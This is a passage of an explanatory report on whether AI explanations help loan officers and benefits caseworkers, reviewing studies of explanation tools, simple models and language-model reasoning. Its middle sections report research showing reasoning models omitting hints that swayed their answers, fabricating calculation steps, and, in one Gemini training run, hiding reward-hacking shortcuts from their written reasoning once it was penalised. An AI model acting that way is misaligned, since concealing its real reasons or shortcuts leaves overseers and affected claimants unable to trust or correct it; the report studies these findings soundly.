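In many experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions, the AI was much better at the task than the people were, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will appear to help, even if they have stopped thinking.

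Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was only about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. Participants earned a bonus for doing well, and on the reviews they could not reach the larger bonuses by copying the AI.

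On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted text supporting that answer reached 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a change that didn't show in the averages. A bank that checked only overall accuracy might see no effect even as its officers got worse at catching bad scores. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes about books were easier to spot, so participants learned to ignore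 it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theoretical reason to expect such results. Software computes an explanation from the model, so the explanation contains information about the model and not about whether the applicant will repay. They argue that it can help people predict the model's output, but can't help them see where the model is wrong unless they bring their own knowledge of the task. If an attribution shows that a large debt raised the score, an officer who knows that the applicant paid it off last week can see that the score is out of date. Without that knowledge, the officer would learn how the model used the debt figure but not that the figure was wrong.

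This is a good argument for giving explanations to people who know about credit, but such knowledge can also mislead them. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, people were more likely to agree with a prediction when the explanation matched their intuitions. An officer who already distrusts debt may accept a wrong score because the explanation lists debt first.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 described earlier are no more encouraging. In the loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, people with explanations gave up correct answers more readily. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, many participants could not predict the AI well even when the highlighting was fully correct.

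### Data scientists misread the charts too

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied people who worked on machine learning, whom the makers of explanation tools might consider a more suitable audience than crowd workers. The researchers watched 11 of them, all at a large technology company, use either SHAP or a tool for simpler models. Each participant had a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers wanted to see whether they would notice six common problems.

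For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the chart showed an obvious jump in the predicted chance of a high income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One remarked that 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income and, without knowing why, decided that this made sense. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because the tools were popular.

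The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and asked what the numbers in the charts meant. For local explanations, the kind an officer would use, 5.6 per cent described the scores accurately and another 16.4 per cent partly so. More than half did not understand them at all, and some confused them with the model's predictions. About half of the participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to put it into use. If people who build models can't say what a score of 30 measures, a bank should not expect its loan officers to work it out from the screen.

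A later experiment found that such tools could even do harm. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), 119 machine-learning practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about a data set and a model. Those without explanation tools got 59 per cent right and took about 20 minutes, while those with them got 41 to 44 per cent right and took three to five minutes. Tools that let people change the inputs and watch the result did no better than fixed charts, although Rong and colleagues' review had generally found interactivity helpful.

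Each question included a wrong answer that the charts made look obvious, which put people with charts at a disadvantage. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tools reduce understanding in general. It is better evidence that a clear chart encourages people to stop looking further, and a loan officer with a queue of applications has even more reason to do so.

### Are simple models easier to understand?

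The officer could explain the whole two-input model to the applicant without Shapley values or counterfactual explanations: "The risk is 70 per cent if you have both high debt and a short job history, and 10 per cent otherwise." She would not have to choose between explanations, and he could work out every change that would help him.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on after-the-fact explanations for important decisions. As Kaur and colleagues summarise her argument, such explanations may not faithfully represent what the model does. A model that is simple to begin with can be understood without them, and it need not be less accurate. One of the models in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study was a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so that people can look at the curves one by one. It was right 90.7 per cent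 of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent for the more complex model that SHAP explained.

That will not be true for every bank. An additive model cannot reproduce the two-input table, because it has to give debt the same effect whatever the job history. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, the best additive fit would put the risk at 25 per cent for someone with high debt alone, when it is really 10, and at 55 per cent for someone with both problems, when it is really 70. With the limit at 20 per cent, the bank would wrongly refuse people with only one of the problems, although its officers could explain these refusals more easily.

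In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether lay people understand simple models better. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. For some participants the model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others eight. Some saw the formula, which in the two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predicted price. Every version predicted the same prices for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

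In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output, a test called forward simulation. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. Showing people a model's formula evidently helps them predict its output only if the formula has very few inputs.

Predicting the model well did not help people correct it. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms that the model priced far too high. Participants should all have estimated a lower price, but those who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. This happened in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, and again in the second, with 750 participants and lower prices.

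The formula did not make people worse at correcting the price in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In the fourth, half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they saw no warning, but made no significant difference if they did. The researchers think that people who were busy with the formula overlooked the unusual combination.

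The study used apartment prices rather than loans, and its participants were not estate agents, so the results may not apply to loan officers. Still, they suggest two cheap changes that a bank could test: having officers assess an application before they see the score, and having the software flag unusual applications. Either might catch more errors than a longer explanation would.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, but the 2024 experiment found no significant difference between the two. In the survey by Xuan, Small and colleagues, lay people had trouble reading even an equation or a decision tree.

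A better argument for simple models is that somebody can check them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent an apartment that their model would misprice because the formula showed them that it overvalued bathrooms. A bank's risk department could find a points table's weaknesses in the same way and warn the officers about them. It could also list every change that would have got an applicant under the limit, and see whether the bank had told him only about the convenient one. These checks would help the officers even if they never read the table.

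### Explanation Cards

If a bank keeps a complicated model, the provider could at least state what each explanation does and does not show. A group of researchers based mainly in Tübingen proposed this in 2026 under the name Explanation Cards. They argue that users can't tell whether an explanation supports the conclusions people tend to draw from it, so the provider, who can test this on the model, should do so and report the result in ordinary language.

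Their sample card for a loan applicant uses a decision tree and old German credit data. It begins with a counterfactual explanation: the applicant should open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds for any larger amount of savings, but only if she does not also open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the outcome. Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks saved, would get the same advice.

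The condition about the checking account shows why a card might be worth having. Hardly anyone would guess that opening a checking account could undo the effect of saving, and neither the applicant nor the officer could have learned this from the counterfactual explanation alone. The researchers also prove that people can learn nothing reliable about the model from a counterfactual explanation unless the explanation keeps working within some region around either itself or the application it starts from. The card gives the size of that region, which may be too small to be useful.

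The sample card for SHAP is for a doctor and is more technical. It plots the age scores of the 50 patients most similar to the patient in question. Two dotted lines around the scores mark how far the prediction could really move if a patient's age changed. The doctor can read the plot in the obvious way if the lines are close together, but should not use it to judge the effect of age if they are far apart. The researchers accept that SHAP is harder to put into plain words and hope that others will design simpler cards.

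For the refused applicant in the two-input model, a card might read: "High debt and a short job history raise the risk only together, so each scored 30 points. Removing either would lower the risk to 10 per cent." An officer who read this would have no reason to make either of the mistakes described earlier.

Nobody yet knows whether officers would read it. The paper proposing the cards leaves experiments with users to future work. The closest evidence is mixed. The short warning about bedrooms and bathrooms helped people correct the model, but it concerned a single apartment and was quick to read. Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists a tutorial on what the scores meant, and most still could not describe the scores.

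A card also would not prevent cherry-picking. The sample loan card explains when one suggested change would work, but it does not list other changes that would also have worked. Bob could give Alice an accurate card about her income and years of work, with all its conditions, and never mention that the model treats men differently.

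## Can language models explain their own answers to operators?

A scoring model gives the loan officer a number, and she needs separate software to explain it. A language model produces text, so an operator can ask it for its reasons. Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office has a language model read a claim for housing support, and the model recommends an investigation. She types "Why?" and gets the reply, "The bank statements show regular deposits that are missing from the claim form." This reason is clear and specific, but it may not be what led the model to recommend an investigation.

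The caseworker may also see reasoning that the model wrote before making the recommendation. Developers train "reasoning models" to work through a problem in writing before answering, which makes them more accurate. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this reasoning instead of the original. The caseworker would then be reading a summary of a text that may misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

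### Explanations before and after the answer

A language model produces text in small pieces, computing each one from all the text so far. When the caseworker asks for a reason, her question and the recommendation become part of that text, and the model continues it. The model can't look up its reasons because it has no record of them. Some of the internal numbers behind the recommendation also feed into the explanation, so the explanation could reflect them, but training does little to ensure this. Developers reward models for answers that people like, and someone rating an explanation can usually judge only whether it sounds right.

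Reasoning that comes before the answer is more plausible as an explanation, because the model uses it as input. If the reasoning notes that the claimant's savings are over the limit, that note can change the recommendation. But the model also uses the claim itself as input, so the recommendation might depend partly on the claimant's surname, for example, even if the reasoning discusses only his savings. The reasoning might also have no effect on the recommendation.

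Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If a mistake in the middle does not change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step. How faithful the reasoning is depends on the model, the task and how the reasoning is structured, so a provider could not test it once and vouch for it on every kind of claim.

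### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether written reasoning omits things that influenced the answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their method was roughly this:

1. They gave a reasoning model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked the question again with a hint that pointed to a different answer, such as a user's opinion.
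3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

Only the hint had changed, so it very probably caused the switch. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so operators cannot assume that long reasoning is complete. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones have long surpassed them.

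The caseworker's files probably contain hints as well. A colleague may have written "something off about this one" in the notes. The model could recommend an investigation because of that remark but explain the recommendation with a page of reasoning about bank statements.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can leave something out and still be right about everything it includes. This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning fabricated, although the paper's experiments used small models with roughly three to eight billion parameters. It helps the claimant less, because if the colleague's remark decided the matter, an explanation that is accurate about bank statements still doesn't give him the main reason.

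Later work is more encouraging in some respects. *Lie to Me* cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than similar models not trained to reason, though the study tested only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people. The paper also cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors. How easy models are to monitor varies sharply between model families.

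Developers can also make omissions more common by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for shortcuts, which are ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

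This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was why it stopped mentioning them in the first run. A well-meaning provider could cause the same problem by penalising reasoning that mentions a claimant's nationality. The model might stop mentioning nationality but still be influenced by it.

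### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's output from its internal computation, without relying on what the model writes about itself.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can see these numbers but can't interpret them directly, because each number usually helps to represent many unrelated things and each idea is spread over many numbers. They therefore train a second, simpler network to rewrite the list as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. To find out what a feature represents, they look at the texts in which it is most active. If these are nearly all about Texas, they label the feature "Texas".

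Next, they trace how the features combine to answer a particular question. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, somewhat as attribution scores do for a model's inputs. They then draw a diagram of the strongest links. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Dallas being in Texas, then connected these to features for Austin being the capital of Texas.

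The diagram could be wrong because it describes the second network's version of the computation, so the researchers check it by altering the features inside the model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had memorised the answer to the whole question, replacing the intermediate step should have made no difference.

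The same researchers used this method to compare how a model reaches an answer with how it explains that answer. They asked Claude to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties, for instance, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

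A model's written reasoning can be faithful on one problem but not on another. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to that answer. The caseworker could therefore find the model's reasoning sound on an easy claim and still be misled by its reasoning on the next one.

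### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have found something similar in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

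In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs raised the average frequency of the answers the researchers were trying to prompt, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. Instead, they said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it.

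Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. In one experiment that supports this, readers of a passage from a novel wrongly said that certain paragraphs had increased its emotional impact. People who had read a version without those paragraphs predicted nearly the same effect, so the first group could evidently have arrived at their reports without observing anything in their own minds.

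These experiments do not show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected errors, and they admit that some of the shoppers may have wanted to avoid looking foolish. They also thought that people report correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was widely cited but no research programme continued its experiments.

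Anthropic suggests a similar explanation for the addition example. Claude may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to develop its own way of doing them. If this is right, both people and models give the reasons that would normally apply. Their reports should be most accurate when the real cause is the obvious one, and least accurate when it is something nobody would expect, like the position of the stockings or a colleague's remark in the notes. Claimants have the most to gain from a true explanation in these unexpected cases.

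Asking more of a model than of a caseworker is arguably unfair for a single decision. But one model may read every claim in a country, so a hidden influence on it affects everyone, while caseworkers have different quirks. Researchers can also remove the suspected influence and run the model again. A caseworker can't forget a file she has read, and her account of how much the recommendation swayed her may be no more reliable than the shoppers' account of the stockings.

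### From a diagram to a sentence

A caseworker can't order a trace of the recommendation in front of her. Tracing requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the makers of most leading commercial models don't share. Outsiders can study models whose parameters are public, and in 2025 Anthropic helped release free tools for tracing some small ones, but using these tools still takes specialist knowledge.

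It is also slow. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, forty recommendations a day would need 120 hours of work, or fifteen full-time specialists. That estimate is for prompts of tens of words, and a benefits file may have thousands. AI assistance, which Anthropic mentioned as a possibility, may have reduced the hours since then, but the office would still need someone to check the results.

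Even this effort captured only a fraction of the computation on short, simple prompts, and some of what the researchers saw may have come from their tools. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish this work, the original diagrams left out the computations that decide where attention goes. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one place in a text to another, for example from a bank statement to the final recommendation. A later method adds some of the missing computations, but the researchers say many questions remain open. The tools of 2026 that describe internal states in words are easier to read, but their descriptions can also be unfaithful. Tracing can still be used to test particular suspicions about a model, but it does not fully explain each answer.

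More is lost when somebody turns the result into a sentence. Imagine that a specialist does trace the caseworker's recommendation and reports the following:

"In the part of the computation we could reconstruct, the feature that contributed most is active on text about undeclared income and on text about cash-in-hand trades. When we suppressed it, the recommendation changed in six of ten rewordings of the claim. Another feature, which we could not label, also contributed."

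The caseworker might tell the claimant, "The system recommended an investigation because of undeclared income." This leaves out the unlabelled feature, the four rewordings that changed nothing, and the part of the computation nobody reconstructed. She could defend those omissions, because the claimant can do little with the details. But she has also left out the main feature's second meaning. If the claimant is a window cleaner, the model may have reacted to his trade rather than to undeclared income. It would be better to say, "The system may have reacted to the kind of work you do." This is about as short, but the caseworker could say it only if the specialist had told her which uncertainty mattered.

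### What makes people follow an answer?

A caseworker who has no trace has only the text to help her decide whether to follow the recommendation. Several experiments have varied one aspect of such text at a time to see how people respond.

Longer explanations make people more confident in a language model's answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People were more confident after long explanations, typically about 60 to 120 words, than after short ones of about 25 to 35 words. They were least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. But the extra text did not help them recognise mistakes. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people who read long explanations would have rated the right one higher about 54 per cent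 of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for those who saw no explanation and 50 per cent for guessing.

Expressions of doubt strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 per cent when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96 per cent when it began "I am certain it's". The percentages are nearly all multiples of four, so each phrase may have had only about 25 responses, but the differences are too large for the small sample to matter much.

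The caseworker therefore needs the wording to match how reliable the answer is. Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people could from the usual explanations. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the models scored 75 to 78 per cent and people scored 59 to 60. When the researchers selected only the cases in which the stated confidence happened to match the internal probability, people judged the answers better. This was a simulation using older models, but it suggests that providers could help operators judge answers by matching the stated confidence to the internal probability, without explaining the model to them.

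In the largest of these experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

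| Shown with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed Theta's wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which is what a caseworker needs. Even when they saw sources without explanations, they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

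The sources were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. Operators may do worse with poor sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased people's trust even when the citations gave the answer little support. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a system that linked each claim in an answer about research papers to evidence. They trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they relied on it.

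Visible contradictions help people catch mistakes. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. When an explanation contradicted itself, people still accepted the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so part of the difference may be due to the questions themselves. If newer models contradict themselves less often, operators will less often get one of the few warnings they can see without special knowledge.

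People are also poor at telling which explanations describe how the model reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine believed that its responses described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. Palod and colleagues asked people whether explanations of science and mathematics answers had helped them understand how the AI got there. People said yes 56.5 per cent of the time for the model's actual written reasoning, and 83 per cent of the time for explanations that a different model, which had no part in producing the answers, wrote afterwards to defend them. A provider that chose explanations by asking customers which were most helpful might well choose the ones written afterwards.

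### Reasons the operator can check

Carrying the 1 correctly shows that 36 and 59 add up to 95, even though Claude did not add them that way. Kim and colleagues also distinguish explaining why an answer is correct from explaining how the model arrived at it. For many tasks, the operator mostly needs the first kind of explanation, which she can check herself.

The caseworker can check the bank statements for the deposits. If they are there and the claim form leaves them out, she has a good reason to investigate, whatever caused the model to flag the claim. She can then truthfully tell the claimant, "The system flagged your claim. I looked at your statements and found deposits you had not declared, so I am asking about them." This explains her own decision and the part the output played in it, but not why the model flagged the claim, which she does not know.

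This works only if the caseworker bases her decision on what she finds. If she would have ordered the investigation anyway, the deposits are a justification she found afterwards. American credit law requires lenders to give the reasons that actually affected the decision, so a lender could not use such a justification. Checking also works much better for facts like the deposits, which the caseworker can look up, than for predictions like whether the loan officer's applicant will repay.

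A checkable reason can also be one-sided, because most files contain something suspicious and something reassuring, and a language model could find true statements to support either recommendation. Palod and colleagues tried giving people arguments both for and against the model's answer. They used five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers to hard entrance-exam questions, four of them wrong. With no explanation, people accepted 60 per cent of the right answers and 54 per cent of the wrong ones. With an argument for the answer only, they accepted 74 per cent of the right answers and 58 per cent of the wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, they accepted 68 per cent of the right answers and 47 per cent of the wrong ones.

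That is the best pattern in the study, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. The figures also do not clearly support the researchers' conclusion that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75 per cent of the right answers and 54 per cent of the wrong ones. They did better than people with no explanation and were right as often overall as those who saw both sides.

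The results for participants who thought they could solve a problem if they had more time are perhaps the most relevant to a caseworker with a queue. These participants judged 64 per cent of the answers correctly when shown arguments on both sides, 62 per cent when shown the full reasoning and 52 per cent when shown a summary of it, which is what the large providers appear to show.

Operators can also ask a language model follow-up questions, which they can't do with a fixed chart. A loan officer with a bar chart can't ask whether higher income helps or hurts, but the caseworker can ask the model which page shows the deposits, or what might innocently explain them. She can check both answers, whereas she couldn't check the answer if she asked again for the model's real reason. Asking "Are you sure?" is less useful, because language models often change their answers when challenged, so a changed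 answer may not mean that the first one was wrong.

An explanation can also discourage people from asking questions. When Theta gave a correct answer with nothing else, 71 per cent of people wrote a question they would have liked to ask it. When it added an explanation, only 28 per cent did, and the figures for wrong answers were almost the same. Opening the sources seems to have helped. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source got 37 per cent of the questions right, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but opened none. The people who opened them may have been more careful to begin with, but it makes sense that opening sources would help.

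A language model can also fit an explanation to its reader, for example by defining a legal term for a new caseworker but not for an experienced one. This could help operators who struggle with charts. The earlier finding that people learn more when a language model develops an explanation with them also suggests this. But Kim and colleagues warn that the qualities that make an explanation easy to follow may also lead people to rely on it too much. They recommend that developers test whether explanations lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as well as whether people find them clear and satisfying. A benefits office could ask for these test results before buying a system.

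## What can an operator learn without technical training?

The caseworker could check a claimant's bank statements without knowing why the language model had flagged his claim. She and the loan officer can also learn a good deal about their models by checking documents, records and their own files. They will learn mostly how well a model works and for whom, and very little about how it produces its outputs.

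### Looking at a model from outside

An operator first needs to know what the output measures, which isn't always what its name suggests. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A nurse who read the score as a measure of how urgently someone needed care would give these patients lower priority. She could avoid this mistake without technical training if she knew that the model predicted deaths among people who had received the usual treatment.

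An operator also needs to know which facts the model uses, because she may have others. A loan officer might know that an applicant starts a better-paid job on Monday. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in American benefits agencies, lists such missing context among the main reasons for human oversight. Sometimes the facts are in the file, but it takes professional judgement to see that they matter. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that language models could trace themes through a Canadian child welfare agency's case notes but could not correctly identify the notes relevant to a family's goals, especially in complicated cases.

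The provider's documents should give the model's error rates and describe the cases used to test it. If the provider tested a credit model only on people with salaries, the officer can truthfully tell a self-employed applicant that the bank has little evidence of how well the score works for people like him. However, the provider may not have this information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academics and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examines recruitment systems that use another company's general-purpose model. It warns that the maker of such a system may struggle to get technical details from the model's developer, which leaves the employer with less information.

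Finally, if the software allows it, an operator can change one of an applicant's inputs and see what happens to the output. This gives her a what-if explanation only for that applicant on that day.

### What does a flag mean?

Error rates are the most useful of these facts, but people easily misread them. Suppose that 2 per cent of benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a tool catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, this is what happens:

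| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flagged claims, 180 are fraudulent, or about 27 in 100. The provider could truthfully advertise the tool as right 95 per cent of the time, since it classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, but nearly three quarters of the claims it flags are honest. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so the small share of honest claims that the tool wrongly flags still outnumbers the frauds it catches.

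A caseworker who knew these figures could tell a claimant, "The system flags about seven claims in every hundred, and most of those turn out to be honest. I'll look at your documents before I decide anything." This is true, and it lets the claimant know that nobody has yet concluded that he cheated. It also reminds the caseworker to look for innocent explanations. She can say it without knowing how the tool works, but she can't explain why it flagged his claim.

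The 27 per cent figure depends on how common fraud is in this office, as well as on the tool. In an office where 10 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the same tool would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones in every 10,000, so two thirds of its flags would be right. An office therefore shouldn't copy the figure from the provider's brochure, but it can work out its own by counting how many of its investigations find fraud. The claim that the tool catches 90 per cent of fraud is harder to check, because the 20 frauds it missed in this office are among 9,330 claims that nobody investigated.

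### How many outputs must someone check?

If a model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, someone who checks 59 randomly chosen outputs has about a 95 per cent chance of coming across at least one error. This is because each output has a 0.95 chance of being right, so the chance that all 59 are right is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. A loan officer who handles forty applications a day sees 59 in about a day and a half.

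The calculation assumes that the checker finds the right answer independently of the output. If she noticed only half of the errors, she would need to check 119 cases for the same chance of spotting one.

A short run of correct results is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model with this error rate will get ten cases in a row right about 60 per cent of the time, so an officer who watches it for a morning may well conclude that it doesn't make mistakes. Even 59 cases without an error are weak evidence about small groups. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the sample will contain about six of them. If the model is wrong about one in five self-employed people, it will still get all six right about a quarter of the time.

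### Errors that nobody reports

In lending, the right answer depends on whether the applicant would repay, which the bank may not learn for years and never learns about applicants it refuses.

Suppose a bank follows its model and lends to 80 of 100 applicants. Four of the 80 default, and 12 of the 20 people it refused would have repaid. The model has made 16 mistakes, but the bank can see only the four defaults. Every mistake the loan officer hears about is a loan she should have refused, so she will learn from experience to be stricter, even though the model more often errs by refusing people who would have repaid.

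Recruiters have the same difficulty, because they rarely learn how a rejected candidate would have done. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters at the Danish job site Jobindex supplement the system's recommendations with their own searches. Recruiters who do this can at least find promising candidates the system left out.

Operators may not learn much even when they see every outcome immediately. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

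On average, they gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Following the labels had made them look right, because more patients in the first group got the drug and so more recovered. At those treatment rates, a physician would typically have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only 14 of the others. To discover the error, she would have had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

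In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Recoveries were now equally common in the two groups, but the physicians still rated the drug at 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

Vinas and colleagues admit that deferring to the system may have been sensible for doctors who knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was untested. Real doctors also have much more information about their patients. But loan officers get less feedback than the doctors in the study did, and following the score likewise determines which outcomes they see.

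### Do professionals notice wrong outputs?

Operators might still recognise a wrong output from their knowledge of the job, but clinicians have a poor record of doing so. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. There are fewer experiments outside medicine, but one of the best concerns caseworkers.

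In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits on 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw suggestions from chatbots whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53 to 100 per cent. The suggestions helped on the whole. Caseworkers on their own averaged 49 per cent correct, and those with the most accurate chatbots averaged 76 per cent.

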